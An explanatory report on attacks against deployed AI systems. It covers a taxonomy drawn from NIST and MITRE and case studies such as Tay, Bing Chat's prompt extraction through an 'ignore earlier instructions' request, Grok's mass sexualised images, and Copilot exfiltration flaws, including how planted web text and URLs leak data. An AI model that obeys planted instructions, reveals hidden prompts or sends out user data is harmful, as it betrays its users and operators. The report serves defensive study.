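# Attacks on deployed AI systems, who makes them, and whether more capable systems draw more of them

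## The kinds of attack, the kinds of attacker, and what would count as evidence

A deployed AI system is an artificial intelligence model in public or commercial use, together with the software, accounts, tools and data around it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known examples, but other systems recognise faces, filter spam, write software or answer a company's email. Attacks and abuse include persuading chatbots to break their rules, hiding instructions in web pages that an AI system will later read, running up bills on stolen accounts, and copying a model by sending it millions of questions. Some kinds of attack are older than these chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first attempts to corrupt the training data of security software to 2006 and 2008,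 against a detector of computer worms and a spam filter.

The intuitive assumption that more capable AI systems attract more attacks is hard to test, partly because "attack", "capable" and "more" can each mean several things.

### The parts of a deployed system

A deployed AI system is built around a model, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that turns an input into an output. In the simplest arrangement that *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes, a user types into a chat window, the provider runs the model on its own servers, and an answer comes back. Most commercial products add several layers. The operator, which may not be the company that trained the model, writes a system prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language that is placed before the user's text and usually hidden from the user. Filters may check the question before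 it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. Many systems also fetch outside content, such as a web page or a company document, and give it to the model along with the question.

An agent is a system that can act as well as answer. Software around the model, which Rescorla calls the agent wrapper, sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. If the model's reply names a tool in a set format, the wrapper runs that tool and feeds the result back to the model, often without notifying the user. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary reply. An agent asked to arrange a meeting with Alice and Bob might call one tool to look up when both are free and another to send the invitation. The whole system depends on ordinary computing resources, including user accounts, access keys, servers and a credit card.

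Much of the trouble arises because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, a design feature that Vassilev and colleagues point out. The system prompt, the user's question and the text of a fetched web page arrive as a single stream. Developers put markers between the parts, but these do not reliably stop a model from treating a sentence in the web page as an instruction. The NIST taxonomy compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a website passes text from a form to its database and the database runs it as a command.

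### Eight classes of attack

A *jailbreak* is an input a user enters in the chat window that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. For example, a pupil using a homework helper that should give only hints gets the full solution by asking for it as part of a story.

In an *indirect prompt injection*, a third party plants instructions in content that an AI system reads, and the system follows them. The user has usually done nothing wrong and is often the victim. Rescorla's example is a research paper with a line instructing any AI reviewer to score it ten out of ten.

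In *data poisoning*, the attacker plants material in training data or in a system's stored memory so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. For example, someone might fill a few hundred web pages with praise for a cheese festival that does not exist, hoping that chatbots later trained on those pages will recommend it. NIST's definition covers only training data, but agents that keep notes between sessions can also be poisoned through those notes, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) added a separate entry for poisoning an agent's memory.

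*Evasion* has been a practical problem for longer than the other kinds of attack. Many AI systems are classifiers, which sort inputs into categories: spam or not spam, one person's face or another's. An evader alters the input so that the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers have built a pair of glasses that makes a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. The filters around a chatbot are often classifiers too, so evasion can also be one step in a jailbreak.

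In a *distillation attack*, the attacker sends a model a large number of queries, against the provider's terms, and trains another model on the replies to copy the first model's abilities. A start-up might put a million geometry questions to a competitor's AI tutor and use the solutions to train its own. Companies also routinely use distillation to make small models from their own large ones. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) treats distillation as a threat when it is done on an industrial scale and outside the provider's terms of service. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, which six large AI companies support, so this definition comes from the model owners' side.

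*LLMjacking* (LLM stands for "large language model") means using stolen credentials or unprotected servers to run AI models at someone else's expense. The attacker doesn't need to fool the model. For example, if a bakery leaves the key to its AI account in a public file, a stranger could use it to run a role-playing chatbot for a month, and the bakery would be billed for it.

*Denial of service* aims to make a system slow or unavailable, either with a flood of requests or with a few that demand a great deal of computing. A prankster who keeps a museum's chatbot busy by asking for endless lists, so that other visitors have to wait, is carrying out a small attack of this kind. A related attack, which MITRE calls cost harvesting, aims to run up the victim's bill. Unlike in LLMjacking, the attacker has no use for the output.

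*Plain misuse* requires no trick. Someone asks a chatbot for fifty glowing reviews of a restaurant that nobody has visited, and the chatbot writes them. The request breaks the provider's rules, but the system does not detect the violation, perhaps because an honest request can look exactly the same.

### How NIST and MITRE divide the ground

Two public reference works give security specialists a shared vocabulary, but they classify attacks differently. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) by the attacker's goal. The attacker may want to stop others from using the system (availability), make it work for the attacker instead of its user (integrity), or extract data or details of the model (privacy). The taxonomy adds misuse enablement to these traditional goals, which means getting around the technical restrictions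 that the owner has put on a system's use. It also sorts attacks by what the attacker controls: the training data, the model itself, the outside resources that the system reads, or only the queries sent to it.

The NIST scheme leaves attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to conventional cybersecurity, so it excludes most LLMjacking. It also excludes plain misuse, because the user doesn't bypass any restriction.

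MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue called ATLAS, modelled on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how hackers behave. ATLAS draws on what MITRE (2023) describes as observed real-world attacks and realistic demonstrations by security teams. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the July edition, lists 16 tactics, which are the attacker's successive aims, such as gaining access, avoiding detection or stealing data. It also lists techniques for achieving each aim. Because ATLAS covers an intruder's whole operation, it includes stolen passwords and rented servers as well as attacks on the model.

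ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means it has worked in a research setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a security exercise or demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means a hostile party has used it in a real incident.

| Class | Where it enters | What the attacker must control (NIST) | Evidence label (MITRE, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | User input | Queries | Realized |
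| Indirect prompt injection | Outside content, tool results | Resources that the system reads | Demonstrated |
| Data poisoning | Training data, stored memory | Training data | Realized (training data) |
| Evasion | Input to a classifier or filter | The item to classify | Realized |
| Distillation attack | User input, in bulk | Queries | Realized (as model extraction) |
| LLMjacking | Accounts, keys, servers | Outside NIST's scope | Realized (as use of compromised credentials) |
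| Denial of service | User input, servers | Queries or resources | Demonstrated |
| Plain misuse | User input | Outside NIST's scope | Realized (as obtaining generative AI for an operation) |

NIST and MITRE define some terms differently. NIST uses "jailbreak" only for something a user types, while MITRE also applies it to altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing. NIST uses "model extraction" to mean recovering details of a model's design and parameters, but MITRE's entry describes training a working imitation on the model's answers, which is much closer to a distillation attack. Anyone who adds up incidents from several catalogues has to check that they use the same terms in the same way.

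Attacks on a system also differ from misuse of a system against other people. Poisoning, evasion, distillation and denial of service are attacks on the system, and they harm its owner or its users. Using a system to produce fake reviews, phishing emails or malicious software is misuse, because the system works as built and the person harmed may never have used it. Jailbreaks fall between the two, since people usually break a restriction in order to use the capability it blocks. Attacks and misuse are worth studying together because both begin with someone working against the provider's rules, and both tend to show up in the same logs, bans and reports.

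### Who attacks

Curious users try a forbidden question once or twice to see what happens, often because a friend or a video suggested it. Some of them are hardly attackers. AI systems sometimes refuse innocent requests, and as Rescorla observes, that gives users a reason to try again with wording that presses the system to comply. In a provider's records, these annoyed customers can look like novice jailbreakers.

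Hobbyists come back repeatedly, treat the restrictions as a puzzle, trade methods and care about being first. Protesters object to the system or to how its developer built it. Some publishers and artists resent the use of their work as training material, and Rescorla mentions two tools, Glaze and Nightshade, that alter images to make them less useful for training image generators. "Attacker" is a contestable word for people who poison their own pictures, since they have signed no terms of service, but their method is still data poisoning.

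Criminals want money, whether they resell stolen access or use a chatbot to write to victims. Their skills vary widely, and Meserole's testimony to a US congressional subcommittee stresses that advanced AI now helps unskilled criminals too. Rival companies want the abilities of a competitor's model without the cost of developing them, so their typical attack is distillation. States and groups working for them want intelligence, influence or the means to break into other networks. Meserole names groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea, mostly for misusing AI systems against other targets. These categories overlap, since a company may act with a government's approval and a hobbyist may start doing it for money.

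Paid testers belong on the list even though they have permission. Providers hire them for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. Providers also offer rewards, called bug bounties, to outsiders who report a weakness. The testers' inputs can be identical to hostile ones. A count of attacks that includes theirs partly measures how much a company spends on security.

### Volume, rate, success and harm

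"More attacks" has at least four meanings. Attempt volume is the total number of attacks that people try on a system in a given period. Attempt rate is that number divided by users or by conversations. Success rate is the share of attempts that achieve what the attacker wanted. Harm is the damage that follows. The first three fit together simply:

successful attacks = conversations × attempts per conversation × success rate

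Suppose that system A handles a million conversations a month and receives 2,000 attempted attacks, of which 10 per cent succeed. System B handles 100 million conversations and receives 100,000 attempts, of which 1 per cent succeed. B receives fifty times as many attempts as A, but half as many per conversation. Each attempt on B is one-tenth as likely to succeed, but B suffers 1,000 successful attacks to A's 200. Either system could accurately be called the more attacked, depending on whether attacks are counted in total or per conversation.

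Real figures raise the same difficulty. Rescorla compares a distillation effort of more than 3 million exchanges, which the AI company Anthropic attributed to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with the 2 billion or more queries a day that OpenAI was reportedly serving in 2025. The two figures come from different providers, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale. Even if all 3 million exchanges had taken place on one day, they would equal about 0.15 per cent of that daily traffic. The effort could also be counted as one campaign, an unknown number of accounts or 3 million exchanges, and each unit gives a different attempt rate.

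None of these numbers tracks harm closely. MITRE's 2023 fact sheet mentions a single attack, on a face recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, with losses of over $77 million. If a hundred thousand people each got a chatbot to swear, they might do no significant damage.

Stronger safeguards can raise the number of attempts while lowering the number of successes, because a person who gets through at the first try has no reason to try again, while one who is blocked may try twenty times. Providers also count only the attacks they notice, so a provider that improves its monitoring will report more attacks even if nothing else has changed. Developers of open-weight models usually cannot count attacks, because anyone can download these models and run them privately. Users can also remove the filters or retrain the model to stop refusing, so much of the misuse of open-weight models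 needs no jailbreak.

### Capability, reach and ease of access

Capability is the difficulty and variety of the tasks a system can do. Reach is how many people use it and how many other products and data sources it connects to. Ease of access depends on price, sign-up checks, regional restrictions and whether the weights are free to download. Any of the three could draw attackers, and they tend to change together. When a company launches a stronger model, it usually advertises it, gains users and builds it into more products. If attacks then rise, we can't tell from the launch alone which change was responsible.

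Reach can matter even when capability stays fixed. MITRE notes that many applications run on the same few models and share their weaknesses, so an attacker who finds a jailbreak in one application can look for others built on the same model. Access sometimes favors less capable models, because an attacker who wants to avoid supervision may have to use an open one. According to Rescorla, the most capable models of mid-2026 were all closed, meaning people could use them only through the provider, while the best open ones were generally somewhat weaker.

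Agents blur the distinction between capability and reach. Access to a user's email lets an agent do more tasks, which increases its capability, and connects it to more data, which increases its reach. Meserole refers to a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent that has all three is a more rewarding target than one that lacks one or more of them, even if both use the same model. Comparing two agents therefore requires recording their connections as well as their test scores.

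### The claim in testable form

The claim that more capable systems draw more attacks can mean simply that total attempts rise with capability, for whatever reason. That could be true merely because capable systems are popular. The stricter version, which is the one worth testing, is that among systems with similar reach, ease of access and safeguards, the more capable ones receive more attack attempts per user or per conversation.

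The best evidence on whether more capable systems draw more attacks would come from a provider that offers a stronger and a weaker model side by side, at the same price and under the same monitoring, and publishes the rate of attempted attacks on each. Decoy servers that differed only in the model they appeared to offer could provide a similar test. A higher rate on the stronger model would be evidence that more capable systems do draw more attacks. Evidence against this would include equal rates, a difference that disappeared after accounting for price or publicity, or a preference among attackers for weaker models with laxer rules. Attempt rates would not show how many attacks succeed or how much harm they do.

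Most published evidence on attacks is limited in what it can show. A case report can prove that a kind of attack happens but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar attempts went unreported. MITRE's "Realized" label doesn't show frequency either, since it applies both to a technique that someone has used once and to one that people use every hour. A growing catalogue doesn't prove that attacks are increasing. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies from one phase of a project with 16 companies, but MITRE also made it easier to submit cases during that phase. Chat logs can yield an attempt rate, but only for the users whose conversations researchers obtain. Interviews reveal the motives only of people willing to talk. Contests and laboratory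 tests measure success under set conditions, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that such evaluations may understate what attackers with more time, money or luck could achieve.

The answer may also differ between kinds of attack. If distillation rose with capability while pranks on chatbots rose with the number of users, a single total for all attacks would hide both patterns.

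## Case reports of users making public AI systems misbehave

Users have been making public AI systems misbehave since at least 2016, when Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Tay, the Korean chatbot Lee Luda, Microsoft's Bing Chat, San Francisco's driverless taxis and the chatbot Grok all made the news because of what people did to them or with them. Those people didn't need to know how to program in any of the five cases.

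### Tay, 2016

Microsoft designed Tay to sound like a good-natured young American woman and let people on Twitter talk to it. Within hours it was parroting racially and politically charged remarks, and it later produced some of its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets before Microsoft suspended it, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Microsoft apologised and withdrew the bot within two days. Tay therefore averaged at least 2,000 tweets an hour, too many for a small team to read before they went out.

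Two features of Tay made this easy. If a user asked it to repeat a sentence, it posted the sentence on Twitter under its own name. Tay also learned from its conversations, so abuse from some users could turn up in replies to others who had not asked for it. Using the repeat function was close to plain misuse, since the function worked as intended. Corrupting what Tay learned was a form of data poisoning, which is harder to repair because the developer has to find and remove what the system has already learned instead of just switching off a function.

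Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. Madhumita Murgia of *The Telegraph*, quoted on Wikipedia, expected the company to present Tay as a well-meant experiment and to steer the debate towards the hatefulness of Twitter users. She thought the bigger problem was the technology. A 2017 essay from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes one of the milder offensive tweets as a "learned response", which also suggests the design was part of the problem. These accounts are compatible. Users may well have coordinated, but they wouldn't have needed much coordination to corrupt a bot that repeated and learned from whatever strangers told it.

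Users seem to have done this mostly for amusement, since some plainly enjoyed getting a large company's product to post vile things. Others may have meant what they typed, and the tweets alone aren't enough to distinguish the two groups.

### Lee Luda, 2020 to 2021

The South Korean start-up Scatter Lab launched the chatbot Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda) on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. The bot had the persona of a 20-year-old student. It attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases. Scatter Lab suspended it in January 2021.

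Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection* reported in January 2021 on a controversy over users sexually harassing Luda, a chatbot made by Scatter Lab. People also complained that Luda used racist, homophobic and ableist language, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. Users may have drawn out some of that language with leading questions, but they probably weren't the source of all of it. Luda could have picked it up from the private conversations Scatter Lab used to build it, which contained about 9.4 billion sentences written by some 600,000 people on the messaging service KakaoTalk, according to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*.

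The company had collected these conversations through two of its other apps. Five days into the controversy, it apologised and admitted it had not properly protected personal information in development records it shared on the software site GitHub, according to Cho's *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*. In April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found eight violations of privacy law and ordered the company to pay 103.3 million won, about $93,000. A class action over the same data reached judgment in June 2025 and is under appeal, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

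The best-established harm in this case came from the developer's handling of data and involved no attacker. The reports support a sexual motive for the harassment but contain little else about the harassers. Luda's persona may have encouraged them, but a persona is the developer's choice and has little to do with how capable a system is.

### Bing Chat's hidden instructions, February 2023

Microsoft's next famous chatbot was far more capable than Tay. On Tuesday 7 February 2023, the company presented a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology. By Wednesday, Kevin Liu, a Stanford University student, had obtained the chatbot's hidden system prompt. Only a limited group of testers had access at the time, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023).

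Liu told the Bing chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions and write out the beginning of the document. This worked because a model receives its system prompt and the user's words as a single stream of text. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* lists the rules he obtained, including one against revealing the chatbot's code name, Sydney. The press called this prompt injection, but it was a jailbreak because Liu typed the words himself.

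Language models can invent plausible text, so Liu's list might not have been real. On Thursday a second student, Marvin von Hagen, got the same list with a different method, posing as an OpenAI developer. Ars Technica took the match as confirmation. According to Forbes' *Hacker Reveals Microsoft's New AI-Powered Bing Chat Search Secrets*, Microsoft or OpenAI then apparently added a filter against Liu's method, and Liu got past that too.

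Liu seems to have acted out of curiosity, which hobbyists also often mention in interviews. He was an AI safety enthusiast. In *Bing chatbot says it feels 'violated and exposed' after attack*, he recalled his reaction to the code name: "Whoa. What is this?" The disclosure embarrassed Microsoft but did little other damage.

Of the five cases, this one best fits the idea that capable systems attract attacks, because skilled people attacked a powerful new model within a day of its launch. But the launch was also the most publicised in AI that week, and Liu's method was not new. Riley Goodside had shown in September 2022 that OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 would follow an instruction to ignore its previous instructions.

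### Traffic cones on driverless taxis, 2023

In the summer of 2023, Waymo and Cruise were running driverless taxis in San Francisco and wanted permission to expand. Safe Street Rebel, a local group that campaigns for cycling, walking and public transport, found that a traffic cone on the bonnet would stop a car. It posted a demonstration on TikTok (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). The car then stayed where it was until a technician came to reset it, according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*. This was in effect a denial-of-service attack. Neither company would explain to reporters why the cones worked.

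A reporter from Mission Local (2023) joined the group on 8 July, its fourth such night in a week. Four people met at about 9:30 p.m. with bicycles and cones, and by 10:40 they had reached their third and last car. According to LAist, Waymo had about 100 cars out at any time that August and Cruise had 300 at night, so three cars would have been less than 1 per cent of the total. The group's posts nevertheless drew millions of views.

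The motive is clearer here than in the other cases because the protesters wanted to explain it. They thought the cars were unsafe and diverted resources from public transport, and they wanted regulators to listen to residents. One organiser told NPR, the US public broadcaster, that a coned car was "a funny image that could captivate people". The organisers spoke anonymously because they were unsure whether their actions were legal.

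The attackers began their campaign because a vote on expansion was approaching, so they were responding to the system's spread rather than its abilities. In August the state's Public Utilities Commission voted 3 to 1 to let both companies carry paying passengers at all hours. Better driving would have addressed the complaint about safety, but not the complaint that the cars competed with buses.

### Grok's images of real people, 2025 to 2026

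Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which is part of the same Elon Musk group as the social network X. People can use Grok privately or through its account on X, which answers publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking that account to edit photographs of real people, mostly women and sometimes children, to undress or sexualise them.

Grok's public account posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) in *The New York Times*. To estimate how many were sexual, the newspaper used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge their content, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, extrapolated its estimate from a random sample, and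 The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces its figures. Two other counts come from Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the non-profit AI Forensics, and from the researcher Genevieve Oh, whose work appeared in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

| Source | Period | Basis | What it counted | Result |
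|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| Oh, in Bloomberg Law | 24 hours in early January | Images posted by the account | Sexually suggestive or undressed people | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
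| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million |

The last three results are equivalent to roughly 160,000, 200,000 and 270,000 images a day. They agree fairly closely, given that their definitions differ and the broadest includes people in swimwear. The figure for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and any mistakes in judging age would add to the uncertainty. Vergnolle (2026) treats this estimate as a minimum in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, which refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

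Sources disagree about whether any of this was an attack. X and xAI told Canada's privacy regulator that "adversarial users" had deliberately got around their safeguards by using innocent-looking words. The updated edition of AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* concluded that users "did not need to circumvent the system", because simple and direct requests worked. AI Forensics is in a good position to judge, since it had collected the pictures and 50,000 public posts mentioning the account. Some users probably did disguise their requests, but they can't account for most of the images if plain requests also worked.

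Most of the episode is therefore better described as misuse of a system against other people than as an attack on the system. Some of it may not have broken the provider's rules, even though it harmed the women pictured. xAI's policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, but X did not announce until mid-January that the public account would no longer make pictures of real people in bikinis.

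The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) concluded that the safeguards were insufficient. In its risk assessment, xAI had foreseen misuse by malicious individuals but not by large numbers of ordinary users, and it had rated the occasional sexual deepfake (a realistic fake image of a real person) as a "low" risk.

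Users had been able to edit images through the public account since about April 2025, and the model that preserved faces well arrived in July. On 23 and 24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X. On 31 December Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and the fourteenfold increase followed. The button was already there for most of the quieter nine days, so publicity looks like a more immediate trigger than the tool itself, although press coverage and imitation were growing at the same time. The tool's quality may still have mattered, because a picture that doesn't resemble its victim is a poor way to humiliate her.

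The users' motives are harder to establish, because sexual interest, hostility to particular women and the wish to join a craze would all produce similar requests. AI Forensics judged that 83 per cent of those making requests appeared to be men.

On 8 January, X limited image generation through the public account to paying subscribers, and xAI began blocking sexualised edits there. By 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10 per cent of the images that AI Forensics sampled showed people in minimal attire. X later told the Canadian regulator that violations had fallen by about half. The regulator replied that it did not know how many violations there had been to begin with, and that the companies had taken more than ten days to introduce these measures after learning of the problem. xAI also said it had extended the block to its own app and website on 14 January. Eight days later, Conger and colleagues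 reported that people could still make sexual content there in private.

Governments reacted more strongly than in any of the earlier cases:

- Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, India sent X a formal notice, and French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*.
- An Amsterdam court in March prohibited Grok from undressing Dutch residents without their consent, on pain of €100,000 a day up to €10 million, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. xAI had argued that it should not be punished for the actions of malicious users. But the campaign group that sued had made a nude video with Grok shortly before the hearing, according to Al Jazeera's *Dutch court bans xAI's Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images*.
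- Canada's regulator found in June that both companies had broken privacy law. It has no power to issue orders, but the companies agreed to quarterly reports and independent audits, according to its news release, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026).
- The British regulator's case is still open. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), which it updated in October, now concentrates on illegal content, and the possible fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.
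- The European Commission opened its own investigation in January, and it was still pending in December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU had assessed Grok.

### Visibility, and what never became news

Most of these cases had an audience. Tay and Grok posted in public, the cones stood on busy streets and appeared in TikTok videos, and Liu's discovery spread as soon as he shared it. Luda is a partial exception, because its users talked to it one to one. Each attempt also produced an immediate result, so people could see what worked and copy it. Neither feature depends on how capable the system is. Tay and Luda were the least capable chatbots of the group but drew heavy abuse, while the known attackers of the much more capable Bing Chat, in its first days, were a couple of curious students. This counts against a simple rule that abuse rises with capability,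 although Bing Chat's restricted access kept most potential attackers out.

These five cases can't show whether more capable systems draw more attacks, because journalists chose them. Journalists would rarely report on a chatbot that thousands of people tried and failed to corrupt, or on one that nobody attacked. The reports also lack the numbers needed to calculate an attempt rate. We know how many tweets Tay sent and how many people talked to Luda, but not how many users baited Tay or harassed Luda. The Grok studies come closest to an attempt rate, but their counts cover only finished images and leave out requests that Grok refused.

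Even the link with public visibility may arise partly because outsiders can count only what they can see. The Canadian regulator asked xAI for a breakdown of harmful images made on Grok's separate app and website, where results are private unless a user shares them. xAI answered that it had no reliable way to produce one.

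## Case reports of instructions and data planted where AI systems will read them

Kevin Liu typed his instructions into Bing Chat, but in indirect prompt injection, an attacker leaves instructions in a web page, email or document for someone else's AI system to read. Data poisoning works more slowly, through training data or stored memory. Neither attack requires an account with the AI provider, and the person using the system may never see the planted text.

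News coverage often mixes flaws that researchers demonstrated on real products with planted text found in use. The demonstrated flaws exposed private emails and files, but there is no public evidence that criminals exploited those flaws. Planted text found in use is more common, and most of it is crude.

### Why planted instructions work

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about hiking boots, and the page's owner has hidden a line telling AI systems to recommend one brand. The attack then takes four steps:

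1. The software around the model fetches the page and converts it to text. Colours and font sizes often disappear, so a line in white letters on a white background, which no human visitor would notice, becomes as legible as the rest.
2. The software joins the developer's system prompt, the user's request and the page into one long sequence.
3. The model calculates its reply from the whole sequence. Training has made it likely to do what an instruction asks, and it has no sure way to tell whose instruction it is.
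4. If the planted line has enough influence, the reply recommends the brand. In an agent, the reply may name a tool instead, and the software runs that tool with the user's permissions.

Database programmers largely solved the similar problem of SQL injection by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no equally reliable separation, because a model has to process the words of a page to summarise them. A rule against following any instruction in outside text would also stop agents from doing useful tasks, such as installing a program by following its online manual.

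Developers can mark outside text as untrusted, filter out suspicious passages and train models to give priority to the user's words. These measures lower the chance that an attack succeeds but don't eliminate it. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

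What an attacker can gain depends on what the system can access and do. If it can only answer questions, the worst result is a misleading or useless answer. If it can read mail and files, planted text can direct it to look for passwords or contracts, although the attacker also needs a way to get them out. Browsing often provides one, because the system can put the data in a web address, and opening that address sends its text to whoever runs the site. An agent that can make payments or run commands could spend the user's money or delete files. If an assistant keeps memories, one successful attack can affect later conversations.

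### Flaws that researchers demonstrated

The best-known case, EchoLeak, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot could later read it, collect other internal data and send that data to the outsider. The employee didn't have to click on anything. According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), several defences failed to stop this, including Microsoft's filter for planted instructions. The security firm Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and it became public on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

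*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 on the same scale. Whether a count of "critical" flaws includes EchoLeak therefore depends on which score is used. The paper also describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. If a user had connected the tool to Gmail, a planted email could make it search the inbox and send out what it found. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

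Two more cases became public in the same week of August 2026. The security firm Varonis had found a chain of three flaws, which it named CoSnitch, in Microsoft's Copilot. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that one click on a malicious link could expose what the victim had told Copilot, as well as emails, stored files and calendar entries if the victim had connected other services. A planted web page could add instructions to Copilot's permanent memory, where they would remain even after a password change.

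Microsoft learned of CoSnitch in December 2025 and released fixes on 18 August 2026. The flaws affected only the consumer version of Copilot, according to the United Nations University and Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes a similar problem, also discovered by Varonis, in Copilot's search tool for companies, which put emails, calendar data and files at risk.

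In the other August case, researchers at the security firm Adversa AI showed that a prepared web page could make Grok send out the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and prompts from the current conversation, according to Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History*. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that a related method got past safety rules in Google's Gemini.

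xAI had not fixed the flaw when these reports appeared. Adversa told the company about it on 3 June and could still reproduce it on 19 August, and Gridinsoft found no public confirmation of a fix. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) compares the usual remedy, a new filter for each new trick, to putting a rail around a dangerous bend when the road itself needs rebuilding.

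Microsoft knew of no customer harmed by EchoLeak, Varonis found no abuse of CoSnitch, and the Grok attack was a controlled demonstration. These reassurances are limited because outsiders mostly have to rely on the provider to say whether anyone else found the flaw first. In ShadowLeak, for example, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own computer and company network might have shown no trace of it.

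These reports also can't show that attackers prefer capable systems. Security firms have good reasons to test Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, because a flaw in a famous product gets more attention and affects more people. A little-used assistant could have the same weakness for years without anyone publishing it.

### How many web pages carry planted instructions

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed public count of instructions planted on web pages. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then checked the matches, because many pages containing such phrases are tutorials or news stories about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion web addresses,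 or about 8 pages per million. Those pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) searched.

Traps for AI agents are still rare on the web, at 8 pages per million, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* described the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with them. The count is a minimum because the search could miss unusual wording and languages other than English, it did not cover instructions inside images, and the archive leaves out most pages behind a login.

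The researchers found another 3,312 instructions through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. They searched both for suspicious phrases, so these additions help describe planted instructions but not estimate how common they are. The combined 15,387 instructions break down by purpose as follows. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one instruction can have several purposes.

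| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Extract secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

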